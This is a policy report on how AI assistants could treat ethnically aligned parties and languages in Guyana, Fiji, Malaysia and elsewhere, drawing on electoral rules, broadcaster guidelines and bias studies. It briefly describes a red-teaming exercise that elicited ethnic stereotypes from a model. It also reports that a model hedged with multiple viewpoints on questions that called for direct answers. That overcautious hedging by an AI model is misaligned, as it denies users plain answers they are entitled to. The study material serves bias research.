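| Stage | A hardliner | A moderate | B hardliner | B moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| **Votes cross between groups:** B moderate's votes go to A moderate | 35% | 40% | 25% | Out |
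| B hardliner's votes go to A moderate | 35% | **65%** | Out | Out |
| **Votes stay within groups:** B moderate's votes go to B hardliner | 35% | 25% | 40% | Out |
| A moderate's votes go to A hardliner | **60%** | Out | 40% | Out |

The moderate from A wins only if enough of B's voters are willing to rank a candidate from A above the alternatives. If they support only their own group's candidates, the hardliner from A wins, as he would if only first choices counted. The rule therefore does little to reward moderation unless enough voters already want it.

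Around 2000, events in Northern Ireland, Fiji and Papua New Guinea encouraged claims that ranked votes could steer divided countries towards moderate, multi-ethnic government. Sixteen years later, Coakley and Fraenkel's *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting* examined what had happened in practice in those three places and in Estonia, Sri Lanka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). These were the only seven deeply divided polities with some experience of using ranked votes to elect a legislature or a president.

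They used ballot transfers to see whether votes cross from one group's candidates to another's, as in the upper half of the table. They also compared each party's share of votes with its share of seats to see whether the system favours the parties it is supposed to favour. They found little support for the claim that the system makes politics more moderate.

Seven cases are not many, and some provide little evidence. In Sri Lanka, every presidential winner before 2024 had a majority of first choices, so officials had never counted anyone's second choice. Fiji provides a fuller test, with disappointing results. The two parties whose leaders had negotiated the 1997 constitution lost heavily in 1999, the first election under the new rules. Moderate parties would have done better under proportional representation both then and in 2001. The government elected in 1999 was multi-ethnic, and gunmen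 rather than voters removed it, as Horowitz can point out, but a multi-ethnic government does not necessarily owe its victory to moderation.

Reilly (2020) argues in *Cross-Ethnic Voting* that voting across ethnic lines is more common than critics believe, and that ranked ballots are only one way to encourage it. Others include requiring parties to organise in several regions and reserving seats whose holders are elected by voters from every group. He grades such systems as strong, moderate or weak. His argument supports integration in general more than it supports ranked ballots.

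Even where integration works, it may not last. Malaysia's Alliance depended on mixed constituencies, but Horowitz describes how its Malay partner gradually influenced the boundaries so that Chinese voters were packed into large, mostly Chinese seats and elected fewer members. Liaras is more pessimistic about electoral rules in general. In his four countries he found no clear relationship between how proportional the system was and the kinds of ethnic appeal parties made, and he advises peace-builders to put their effort elsewhere.

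An assistant can't change an electoral system, but it faces the same problem as those who design one. Rules that assume voters are moderate and open to persuasion work badly for voters who aren't. But if the rules assume that everyone speaks for a group, they can lead more people to do so.

### Northern Ireland: communities in government, parties on air

The 1998 Agreement ended most of the violence between Northern Ireland's unionists, who are mainly Protestant and want to stay in the United Kingdom, and its nationalists, who are mainly Catholic and want a united Ireland. It requires whichever state governs the territory to do so with "rigorous impartiality" and on the basis of "parity of esteem" for both communities. This requirement binds governments, while broadcasters have a duty to be impartial under other laws and have carried it out quite differently.

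In the Northern Ireland Assembly, members register as unionist, nationalist or other, and certain decisions need enough support from both unionists and nationalists. A vote from a member of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, therefore counts for less in those decisions. The rules for election coverage don't use these categories. Ofcom's *Section six* (2024), part of the UK regulator's broadcasting code, requires broadcasters to give parties "due weight" based on past or current support, and to consider covering others with significant views.

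The BBC turned this into more specific instructions for the 2022 Assembly election in its *Election Guidelines 2022*:

| Parties | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), Sinn Féin | Similar levels |
| Ulster Unionists, SDLP, Alliance | In proportion to support, up to the level of the two largest |
| Greens, Traditional Unionist Voice (TUV), People Before Profit | More than small parties without seats |
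| Any party with at least 12 candidates across at least 6 constituencies | Its manifesto launch and at least one substantial item |

The DUP is unionist and Sinn Féin is nationalist, so the first row also balances the two communities, but only because these happened to be the two largest parties. If both had been unionist, the same method would have given unionists the most airtime. Alliance does better under the BBC's rules than under the Assembly's, because its supporters count as much as anyone else's.

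The BBC tells its staff to rely on editorial judgement "rather than mathematical formulae". A daily news programme should normally reach a fair balance within each week and can't leave another programme to correct an imbalance.

The Green Party complained that the BBC had interviewed the leader of the TUV, a hardline unionist party, in a series of leaders' interviews on *The View*, but had put the Green leader on *Sunday Politics* instead. The Greens had won two seats in 2017 and the TUV one. Ofcom's *Decision of the Election Committee on a due impartiality complaint* (2022) rejected the complaint, holding that due impartiality doesn't require an equal division of time. The parties' past votes were similar, but the TUV averaged 9.4% in nine recent polls and the Greens 3.1%. The programmes had the same presenter, the same studio and similar audiences (65,000 and 48,000 viewers), and each had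 directed viewers to the other.

The polls were a better guide than the seats, since the TUV went on to win about 7.6% of first-choice votes and the Greens about 1.9%. Even so, the method makes it harder for a small party to grow, because its coverage depends on its existing support, which depends partly on coverage. Ofcom's extra duty to consider "significant views" helps a small party only if an editor thinks its views are significant.

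Names need a different method because they can't be divided in proportion to votes. Nationalists generally call Northern Ireland's second city Derry, and unionists generally call it Londonderry, its legal name. The BBC's long-standing practice, set out in its news style guide, not its election rules, is to say "Londonderry" first and allow "Derry" after that. This resembles the answer that gives Fiji's legal definition first and then explains the other usage.

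Unlike a newsreader, an assistant can copy each user's word, using "Derry" with someone who writes "Derry" and "Londonderry" with someone who writes "Londonderry". This is fine as long as both users get the same facts. Copying is riskier with "Fijian", because the two sides use the word for different sets of people.

### Guyana: a code without penalties

Guyana's media have tried to keep the peace with fewer means of enforcement. Unrest followed the elections of 1997 and 2001, and many people blamed television talk shows for inflaming it. Before the 2006 election, media owners and editors agreed to a voluntary code that asked them to cover the parties fairly and not to incite ethnic hatred. The Elections Commission's Media Monitoring Unit measured how much time or space newspapers and stations gave each party, and judged whether the coverage was favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

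The 2006 election was unusually peaceful. The code may have helped, though churches, parties and foreign donors were also working to prevent violence. Publicity worked less well on state media. In 2011 the chairman of the commission, which counted the coverage, criticised state television and the state newspaper for favouring the governing PPP/C, but the commission had no power to fine them or take them off the air. The government did have power over licences. Shortly before the 2011 election, President Bharrat Jagdeo, who had an interest in the result, ordered the suspension of a television station critical of him, then postponed it until after the vote.

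An assistant's testers should recognise that counting each party's coverage misses hostile remarks that name no party. Suppose a station gives the PPP/C and its main rival 60 minutes each, with the same mix of praise and criticism. Between those items, a talk-show host warns listeners that "those people" are coming for their jobs. He names no party, so the station's figures stay balanced. A code against incitement covers the remark, but somebody has to listen for it separately.

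### Two policies for an assistant

An assistant could follow a community policy or an issue policy. Under a community policy, it names the ethnic groups concerned and presents each group's views, much as power-sharing gives each group a seat. Under an issue policy, it organises the answer around the question and mentions ethnicity only if the user asks about it or if ethnicity helps explain something.

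Suppose a user asks whether Guyana's APNU–AFC government was right to close several sugar estates in 2016 and 2017. Under the community policy, the assistant would explain that many Indo-Guyanese saw the closures as an attack on villages that had depended on sugar for generations, and that many Afro-Guyanese resented paying to keep the estates open when bauxite workers in Linden had also lost their jobs. It would then need an Amerindian view and one from Guyanese of mixed heritage. It may have no good evidence of either and might invent them.

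Under the issue policy, the assistant would begin with the state sugar company's losses, the cost of keeping the estates open, the jobs lost and what the workers received. It would then mention that most of the workers were of Indian descent and that the government drew most of its support from people of African descent. Readers need that fact to understand why the argument over the company became one about race.

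The community policy works well for catching omissions. An assistant that has to ask how a decision affected each group is less likely to repeat what people in the capital think of a village, or what the majority thinks of a minority. The policy suits disputes in which the parties are groups, such as one about Indigenous land.

Recognising groups fails when the assistant assumes that everyone in a group shares one opinion. The easiest source for what the Indo-Guyanese think is usually a party or the loudest organisation, so the answer leaves out an Indo-Guyanese economist who favoured the closures. Voters can at least remove a politician in a power-sharing cabinet, but they have no vote on how an assistant describes their community's views.

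The issue policy leaves room for that economist, and for parties such as WIN in Guyana and the NDP in Suriname that don't speak for one group. Its condition "if it explains something" is a weakness, because a cautious company may train its assistant to decide that ethnicity never explains anything, which produces the Georgetown reply again. The issues themselves can also reflect a majority's assumptions. In a country where one group has had better schools, an answer organised around "efficiency" and "merit" favours that group's case, even though both words sound neutral.

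The issue policy is the better default, but the community policy's main question should be kept as a check. Before finishing, the assistant can ask whether its answer leaves out a group with an unusual share of the gains or losses. If it does, the assistant should add the missing facts about that group, which is easier to do honestly than attributing an opinion to it. For the sugar estates, this means adding facts about the workers and their villages, but it doesn't require giving an Amerindian view of sugar.

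### Why an assistant can't simply copy a broadcaster

A broadcaster can balance one programme with another. The BBC could interview one leader on Thursday and another on Sunday because many of the same people watch both. An assistant can't rely on this, so it has to achieve balance within each conversation. If 1,000 people ask about the invented country's election, and 500 get an answer that covers only P while the other 500 get one that covers only Q, the answers are balanced on average but no user has received a balanced answer.

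Broadcasters ration coverage by votes partly because airtime is limited, and an extra interview with a small party takes a slot from someone else. An assistant doesn't have this constraint, so it can fully answer a user's question about the TUV or Guyana's FGM without taking coverage away from larger parties.

Private answers also change what people hear about one another. A unionist listening to the radio in Belfast will hear Sinn Féin's case whether she wants to or not, and she knows her nationalist neighbours have heard the same programme. If she asks an assistant only about her own side, she may never hear the other side's case. But privacy also lets her ask a blunt question about another community without offending anyone. She can then ask a follow-up, which makes the issue policy safer for an assistant than for a newsreader, who has one chance to include the ethnic background.

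Nobody outside the company can tell when the assistant's answers go wrong. The Greens took their complaint to the BBC on 5 April 2022 and had Ofcom's decision on 28 April, a week before the vote. They could complain because the interviews were public, and Ofcom could judge because the BBC could list each party's appearances by date and programme. A party that suspects an assistant of slighting it has no such list. It can ask the assistant its own questions, but it can't see the answers other people get.

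## What is known about how models treat parties, languages and ethnic groups

A party can't see the answers an assistant gives other people, but researchers can put the same questions to many models and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this for parties or elections in Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago, Suriname, Fiji or Malaysia. So nobody can yet say whether ChatGPT describes the PPP/C more positively than WIN, or whether Claude explains PAS as well as the DAP. Experiments elsewhere give some idea of what to look for, and several suggest that the language of a question affects the answer.

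### Where a model puts the middle

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages. In each language, every model wrote about 14 topics, such as democracy, religion and immigration. For each topic, it wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in reply to neutral requests. This produced about 74,000 passages.

The researchers then calculated each model's "neutral point" for each language and topic. They turned the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell that model's case for the position from its case against it. The classifier scored each neutral passage by which case it resembled more. The neutral point is the average of those scores, after some rescaling.

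The neutral point is halfway between a model's own essays for and against a policy, so nobody has to decide what a truly neutral text would look like. But that point can differ between languages even when the neutral text is rated the same. Suppose readers rate a model's English essays at +8 for a policy and −8 against it, and its neutral summary at 0, the halfway point. In Hindi, the summary and the essay for the policy get the same ratings, but the essay against it rates only −2. The halfway point is now +3, so the summary is closer to the case against. A shift between languages may therefore mean that the neutral text leans to one side, or that the model argues one side less forcefully.

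| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | About 7% |
| Topic | 26% | About 3% |
| Model, alone or in combination | 12% | About 1% |
| Different prompts to one model, in one language, on one topic | – | 88% |

Language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both effects were small compared with that of the prompt itself. The ten prompts in each set differed in wording, aspect of the topic and kind of text requested, and the 88% barely changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. The way a Malaysian phrases a single question will probably affect the answer more than the language she uses. The language effect shows up in averages, so it matters more for a whole community that asks in Tamil than for any one member of it.

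No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a company can't fix the problem with one correction per language. Switching assistants wouldn't help much either, because the average pattern of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh fairly well (correlation 0.61).

Some of the language effect may come from the translations, since the researchers used only one set. Swapping one neutral phrase in the request for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.28, and changing the model by 0.09. Human readers checked passages in only four of the languages.

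The researchers also used Anthropic's grading method on 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position. An AI grader marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, with the worst results on gender, immigration and climate change. Other AI graders were more lenient, and one passed 97% of pairs, but they found the same topics weakest. When a pair was uneven, the passage in favour was usually better. Models also hedged more when arguing against a position. A tester who compares "defend Article 153" with "oppose Article 153" could therefore mistake a general weakness in arguing against positions for a bias towards Malays.

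### Disputes in which each side has its own language

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models take sides on 24 contested issues, collecting 3,117 answers. Seven of the issues were disputed between countries with different languages. For these, they asked in both languages, with three wordings in each, and took the majority answer.

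Models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. This appears to mean 18 of 49 combinations of model and issue, because two models couldn't answer the translated questions. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

Alali and colleagues conclude that models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in, though they don't report how many of the reversals favored that side. They suggest that Turkish texts more often present the Turkish case, and that a question in Turkish makes a model rely more on those texts. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't have the training data to check it.

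The tendency also has clear exceptions. On the 2022 invasion, all seven models' answers favored Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian. Some reversals may just reflect unstable answers, because rewording the question in English changed every model's stance on at least one issue. Many of the prompts also asked which of two named countries was justified, which pushes a model to choose. Asking it to explain the dispute might produce a smaller difference.

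### When a language marks an ethnic group

Suppose a Malay father in Penang asks in Malay whether the government should accept the certificate of Chinese private schools, and a Chinese mother there asks the same question in Mandarin. If the international result carries over, each will get an answer that leans towards the view most common in their own language, even if the assistant never guesses their ethnicity.

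How likely this is depends on the country, because language separates ethnic groups much more in some of the five than in others. The 16 languages that Amayuelas and colleagues tested include only some of the languages spoken there.

| Country | Among the 16 languages | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana | English | Creolese |
| Trinidad and Tobago | English | Trinidadian and Tobagonian creoles |
| Suriname | None of the main ones | Dutch, Sranan, Sarnami, Javanese |
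| Fiji | English, standard Hindi | iTaukei, Fiji Hindi |
| Malaysia | English, Chinese | Malay, Tamil |

Indonesian was among the 16 and is closely related to Malay, but most Indonesian text is about another country's politics.

In Guyana, a person's language is weak evidence of their ethnicity, because most of the population speaks Creolese, an English-based creole, as a mother tongue (*Guylingo*, 2024). Suriname also has a shared language, Sranan, which *Towards a general purpose machine translation system for Sranantongo* (Zwennicker and Stap, 2022) credits with breaking down the language barrier between the country's social groups. But a question in Sarnami probably comes from a Hindustani.

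The risk is greater in Fiji and Malaysia. Someone who writes in iTaukei is probably indigenous, and a Malaysian who writes in Tamil is probably Indian. Malay is a weaker sign of ethnicity, since it is the national language and schools teach it to everyone.

Findings about disputes between countries may not apply to political disputes within a country. Most Greek text about the Aegean comes from one side of the dispute, whereas Malay text about Malaysia comes from the government, the opposition, five competing Malay parties and their critics. No single position necessarily dominates the Malay text.

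Much of the text in the other languages comes from abroad. Most Chinese text has nothing to do with Malaysia, and most Hindi text is about India. A model that answers a Hindi question about Fiji may therefore reflect opinion in India more than opinion in Fiji. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) reports an experiment that points in this direction. LLaMA-3 attached 85.5% of its stereotypes about women's rights to Arabs when it wrote in English, but 70.6% to Indians when it wrote in Hindi. The language seemed to change which people the model treated as local, so a model answering an Indo-Fijian user in Hindi could wrongly assume the question is about India.

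For iTaukei, the more likely problem is a shortage of training text. An assistant may give iTaukei speakers vaguer or less accurate answers than English speakers get, which is unfair to them even if it favours no party.

### Parties whose words are harder to predict

A different kind of unequal treatment could affect parties directly. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well models predict what parties write and say. A language model gives a probability to each successive piece of a text, known as a token. For a text *t* of *L* tokens, to which the model gives the probability *P*(*t*), the perplexity is

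2^(−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*)).

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token one in sixteen, the perplexity is 16. Higher perplexity means the text is less predictable to the model.

Lerner and Yvon ran ten models on manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages, and in most languages the models predicted some parties' texts better than others'. In ten of the languages, they could rank five families of parties on a closely related measure, with scores from 0 (least predictable) to 4 (most predictable). Each family would score 2 if a model treated them all alike. Social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

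This can affect the translations users get. In speeches from the European Parliament, the models tended to translate a party group's speeches worse when its words were harder to predict. Training the models to follow instructions barely changed the ranking of parties. If the same happened in Malaysia, a user who asked for English translations of Malay speeches from two parties might get a faithful translation for one party and a clumsy translation for the other.

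These findings do not show that models treat ethnic parties badly. The five families did not include ethnic parties, and a European radical right party has little in common with a party of Hindustanis in Suriname. The texts included English and Dutch but no Malay, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese or iTaukei. High perplexity is also not a sign of disapproval. In the European Parliament, the models did best with the two large traditional groups and worse with most of the smaller ones, including the Greens and the liberals. Familiarity may matter more than ideology. If so, new or small parties such as WIN or the Tobago People's Party would be at a disadvantage, while UMNO, which has produced speeches for 80 years, might do fairly well.

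### Chatbots as voting advisers

Tests of voting advice come mostly from Europe and the United States. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that used a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 general election. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when the researchers asked whom to vote for. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches a voter's views to party positions. The models' answers, especially those of larger models, matched left-leaning parties best, and the language of the questions affected the result.

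In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen (2026) asked models how they would vote on real motions and compared their choices with the parties' actual votes. The study covers 2,701 motions in the Netherlands, 10,584 in Norway and 2,480 in Spain, with 9 to 15 parties in each country. This method suits Suriname better than a two-sided test because it doesn't require anyone to decide which parties are opposites.

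All three methods compare policies, which limits what they could detect in the five countries. A Trinidadian version might show that a model agrees with the UNC about public-sector pay, but not whether the model writes more warmly about UNC voters or PNM voters. A model can also agree with a party's policies without advising users to vote for it. In the American experiment with users' own accounts, ChatGPT almost never recommended a vote outright.

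Models' factual errors may affect more voters than their political leanings do. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The test dates from May, and newer models may do better. But American elections get far more coverage than Surinamese ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors about Suriname.

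### Stereotypes in ordinary answers

The closest thing to a direct test of ethnic bias in any of the five countries took place in Singapore in November 2024. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, including Malaysia, looked for stereotypes in four models, among them Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They had to write as ordinary users and avoid tricks, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from IMDA, the government agency that ran the event. The Malaysian team ranked race and ethnicity as its main concern. Its examples included the stereotypes that Chinese people care too much about money and that Malays are laid back.

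A tester on the Singapore team asked the model to write a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to choose "relevant names". The model gave the gambler a Chinese name (Kok Wei), the drinker an Indian name (Siva) and the drug user a Malay name (Razif), although the tester had not mentioned ethnicity. A test that swaps party names would not detect this stereotyping, because the story mentions no parties.

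The experts flagged 829 answers in English and 1,380 in regional languages. Reviewers agreed that 49% of the English answers and 67% of the regional-language answers were biased. Malay was one of the languages with a relatively high figure. These figures don't show how often models stereotype people, because the experts were looking for bias, earned points for finding it and submitted only the answers they thought were bad. The models are also two years old. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) dealt with leaks of private data, so it doesn't update these findings on stereotypes.

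More recent figures come from Africa. *SAFARI* (2026) collected stereotypes from people in several countries, many of them about ethnic groups and others about gender or occupation, and measured how often six models endorsed them. These are the rates for the three newest:

| Country and language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, English | 36.2% | 22.0% | 28.5% |
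| Kenya, Swahili | 38.8% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Ghana, English | 21.4% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Ghana, Akan | 34.4% | 19.5% | 29.5% |
| Nigeria, English | 18.7% | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 30.7% | 16.8% | 30.2% |

All six models endorsed more stereotypes in Akan and Hausa than in English, while in Swahili most endorsed slightly fewer. Many Kenyan peoples share Swahili, whereas Akan and Hausa are more closely tied to particular ethnic groups. Three languages are too few to show that models express more prejudice in languages that mark a group, and Swahili may simply have more and better training text. The results do show that a model that behaves well in English may not behave as well in a user's other language.

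A good score in a small language can also be misleading. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested models on pairs of nearly identical sentences about groups in Goa, India. A score of 50% means that a model has no overall preference for the stereotyped sentence. Stereotypes about occupations scored between 62% and 75% in English, but average scores in Konkani, the local language, were close to 50%. The models may have been fairer in Konkani, or they may not have understood it well enough to show a bias. A good result in iTaukei or Sarnami would be open to the same doubt.

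*MyCulture* (2025), a knowledge test, could help settle this for Malay. It contains 2,600 questions in Malay about Malaysian culture, and models' accuracy fell by more than 17% when they had to answer without a list of options. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a Singaporean safety test, includes questions in Malay, Tamil, Chinese and Singlish that prompt a model to single out Chinese, Indians or Malays. Malaysian researchers could adapt it fairly easily, though it covers ethnic groups but not parties.

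### What Malaysian readers accept

Only one of these studies, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), asked Malaysians of different backgrounds to judge models' answers about local disputes. It analysed the judgements of 20 people: nine Chinese, five Malays, two Indians and four from indigenous peoples of Sabah and Sarawak. The researchers had an AI model write prompts on topics that recur in Malaysian online discussions, such as language, religion and government, and kept 107 prompts after filtering. Three models answered each prompt, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not.

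At least two of the three answers won a majority on 79% of the prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that companies lose something when they train a model towards a single best answer. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. 1957 is right for Malaya, but people in Sabah and Sarawak may think of 1963, when their states joined Malaya to form Malaysia.

The illustration is better evidence than the 79%. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement had been an independent 65% chance, a given answer would have won a majority with probability

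3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72,

and at least two of the three answers would have done so on about 81% of prompts. The result is therefore what one would expect from generous readers who had no ethnic differences at all. It doesn't show that there were none, since the researchers assigned participants to prompts at random. Three Chinese readers may have judged one prompt, and two Malays and a Kadazan-Dusun another.

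To find out whether Malays and Chinese accept different answers about politics, researchers would need several readers from each group to judge the same answers.

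## How the rules and the tests could change

No set of rules can make an assistant completely neutral between parties, in Guyana or anywhere else. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a moderate view is still a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. There are technical obstacles too, because people with political views write a model's training text and rate its answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still lean one way in a particular reply.

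They still think neutrality is worth pursuing because it comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it. The last column of the table, added for this report, applies each approach to countries where parties follow ethnic lines.

| Approach | What it means | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Right for ethnic threats, wrong for questions about parties |
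| Avoidance | It says something related but gives no direct answer | Poorly, since users still need the answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Well, if it doesn't assign one view to each ethnic group |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Well for one-sided speeches, but a label doesn't make a threat safe |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers consistently, whoever the user is | Very well |
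| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own leaning | Badly, since each community could get its own history |
| System transparency | The company publishes the model's known biases | Well, if it does so for each country and language |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different leanings coexist | Badly, if each community ends up with its own assistant |

Uniform neutrality fits these countries best. Fisher and colleagues write it as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), meaning the model's answer to question *x* stays about the same when the information about the user changes from *K* to *L*. The assistant gives up some useful tailoring as a result. Consistent answers can also still be poor, since an assistant can tell every user in Guyana that the PPP "rewards its supporters".

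An assistant can apply reasonable pluralism too widely. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers, though the researchers thought all the questions called for a direct answer. An assistant that answers this way might tell an Indo-Fijian teenager that people disagree about whether she is Fijian before telling her that she is Fijian by law.

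### Eight rules for parties and peoples

Some of the rules below already exist, at least in part, in company policies or research. The others, marked with a dash, are untested suggestions based only on the five countries.

| Rule | Published source | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve people equally, whatever their group | Fisher and colleagues; OpenAI's fairness rule | The voter called Mohammed in Arima |
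| Describe parties by record and programme, in terms their supporters accept | Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test, for the terms only | Trinidad and Tobago's similar programmes |
| Do not carry claims about a party over to a people | – | The Georgetown reply |
| Do not infer party from ethnicity, or ethnicity from party | – | Voters who crossed ethnic lines in Guyana and Trinidad |
| Give every significant group a minimum of attention, then divide the rest by support | OpenAI, for the division by support only | Small groups such as Guyana's Amerindians |
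| State disputes over names | OpenAI's advice on contested terms | The word "Fijian" |
| Disclose legal limits | OpenAI | Malaysia's Sedition Act |
| Decline appeals to ethnic hostility, even if both sides could have them | OpenAI's ban on targeted manipulation, in part | The two equally frightening speeches |

Describing a party in terms its supporters accept is harder than using calm language. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models short passages on what German and Dutch parties wanted in the 2025 elections, and asked about the parties' positions. The models seldom praised or criticised a position, but they tended to soften the parties' language. Among German parties, they did this most to the AfD, a radical right party. They softened the language less when the researchers replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A", which suggests that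 the name was part of the cause.

An assistant could make the same mistake with SODELPA in Fiji by describing its defence of indigenous land rights as "support for rural communities". SODELPA's voters would not recognise their party in that description, and its opponents would not learn what they are opposing. If a party's own words insult another group, the assistant can quote and attribute them without adopting them.

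The rule against inferring party from ethnicity addresses a known tendency of language models. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model, Command R+, disproportionately treated White people as conservative and mostly treated every other racial and ethnic group as liberal. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when researchers attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese individual would be expected to agree with the Chinese government.

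An assistant that reasons this way could treat an Indo-Trinidadian who criticises the UNC as insincere or confused. The rule still allows the assistant to report how a group voted, because that describes a pattern without guessing how any one person voted.

### How a minimum of attention would work

When an assistant compares parties in an election, covering each party it includes in equal depth is still the best starting point. A minimum level of attention for each view matters more in disputes where several views have very unequal support and OpenAI's rule on proportional attention would leave the smallest view with almost none.

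Suppose a reply has *W* words, *m* views and a minimum of *f* words for each view. A view with share *s* of the public's support would get

*f* + *s*(*W* − *mf*) words.

In the earlier example of a land dispute, the three views had 60%, 30% and 10% support, so dividing 600 words by support gave them 360, 180 and 60. If each view first gets a minimum of 100 words and the remaining 300 are divided by support, they get 280, 190 and 130. The most popular view still gets the most space, and the least popular gets enough for an argument and some evidence. The minimum should go to each distinct view rather than each party, because otherwise a group could gain space by splitting its party in two.

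An assistant needs to decide who is significant, though it doesn't need to count words this exactly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test from the mathematics of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* views, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should find its view among them. The test depends on how many people share a view, so nobody has to draw up a list of ethnic groups.

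The test is too strict for some small groups, however. Amerindians were 10.5% of Guyana's population in 2012. Even if they all agreed, the test would guarantee their view a place only in an answer with room for ten views. A group should therefore also qualify if it has an unusual stake in the question, as Amerindians do in questions about village land.

### A clause for the rulebook

OpenAI separates direct instructions to its models from commentary for human readers. A clause on parties and peoples could do the same and leave the reasons out:

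> Give people the same account of politics whatever their ethnicity, name or language. Describe a party by what it has done and what it proposes, in words its supporters would accept as accurate. Say who did what, and never treat a party's conduct as the conduct of the people who tend to vote for it. Do not guess a person's party from their ethnicity, or their ethnicity from their party, but you may report how groups have voted, with dates and exceptions. Cover every group that is large or has an unusual stake in the question before giving more room to views with more support. If a name is in dispute, explain who uses it and what they mean by it. If the law prevents you from giving part of an answer, say what kind of material is missing and why. Do not write appeals to ethnic fear or hostility for anyone, even if you would write them for every side.

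Users should be able to override the sentence on coverage, because someone who wants a speech for one party doesn't want the other side's case in it. Nobody should be able to override the last sentence, which applies to a message's content and so would cover a threat addressed to "everyone in Region 6" as well as one addressed to "Indian voters".

Even with the clause, OpenAI's separate ban on persuading a specific demographic group would still burden a candidate who wants to reassure voters from another group. The company could allow a speech meant to reassure them if the candidate would be willing to give it in front of everybody. But campaigners could then ask for a different friendly message for each group, and an assistant that sees only one conversation could not tell whether the promises conflicted.

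Under this clause, the assistant could give a better answer to the user in Georgetown who asked it to compare Guyana's two traditional main parties:

> The People's Progressive Party (PPP) governs Guyana and won 36 of the 65 seats in 2025. The People's National Congress (PNC) leads an alliance, APNU, which won 12. A newer party, We Invest in Nationhood, won 16, and I can add it to the comparison. The PPP governed from 1992 to 2015 and has governed again since 2020. In 2025 it campaigned on infrastructure and jobs, and its supporters credit it with managing rapid growth from oil. EU observers reported misuse of state resources in that campaign. Some Afro-Guyanese say PPP governments have shut them out of public jobs and contracts, and I can look for hiring and contract records. The PNC governed from 1964 to 1992, and most historians regard the elections that kept it in office as rigged. It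 led a coalition government from 2015 to 2020. After the 2020 vote, election officials announced fraudulent results that favoured that government, and a recount showed that the PPP had won. In 2025 APNU campaigned on sharing oil revenue more fairly. Most Indo-Guyanese voters have traditionally backed the PPP and most Afro-Guyanese voters the PNC, but many people vote differently, and APNU lost much of its support in 2025.

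This reply mentions ethnicity where ethnicity explains something, and attributes each act to a government, a party or officials. It states the complaint about jobs as the people who make it would, instead of attributing it to "its supporters".

A PNC voter could still object that the reply is harder on her party. The difference follows the evidence, but some wrongs are easier to document than others. Observers and a recount exposed the false totals of 2020, whereas unfair hiring appears only as a pattern across thousands of appointments, and only if someone collects the data. An assistant that reports only well-documented faults will favour parties whose faults are hard to document. The offer to look for records is therefore important, and if the assistant has the tools, it should search for them without being asked.

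### Change one thing at a time

Anthropic's test swaps the two political sides. In countries where parties follow ethnic lines, testers should also swap the user's stated group and the language, and make each change separately. Peters and colleagues did this by keeping a standard version of each question and changing only the party's label or only the language of the answer.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a difference could mean |
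|---|---|---|
| The party | Question, user, language | The model treats one party more generously |
| The user's stated group | Question, party, language | Two communities get different accounts of the same events |
| The language | Question, party, user | Speakers of one language get a different or weaker answer |

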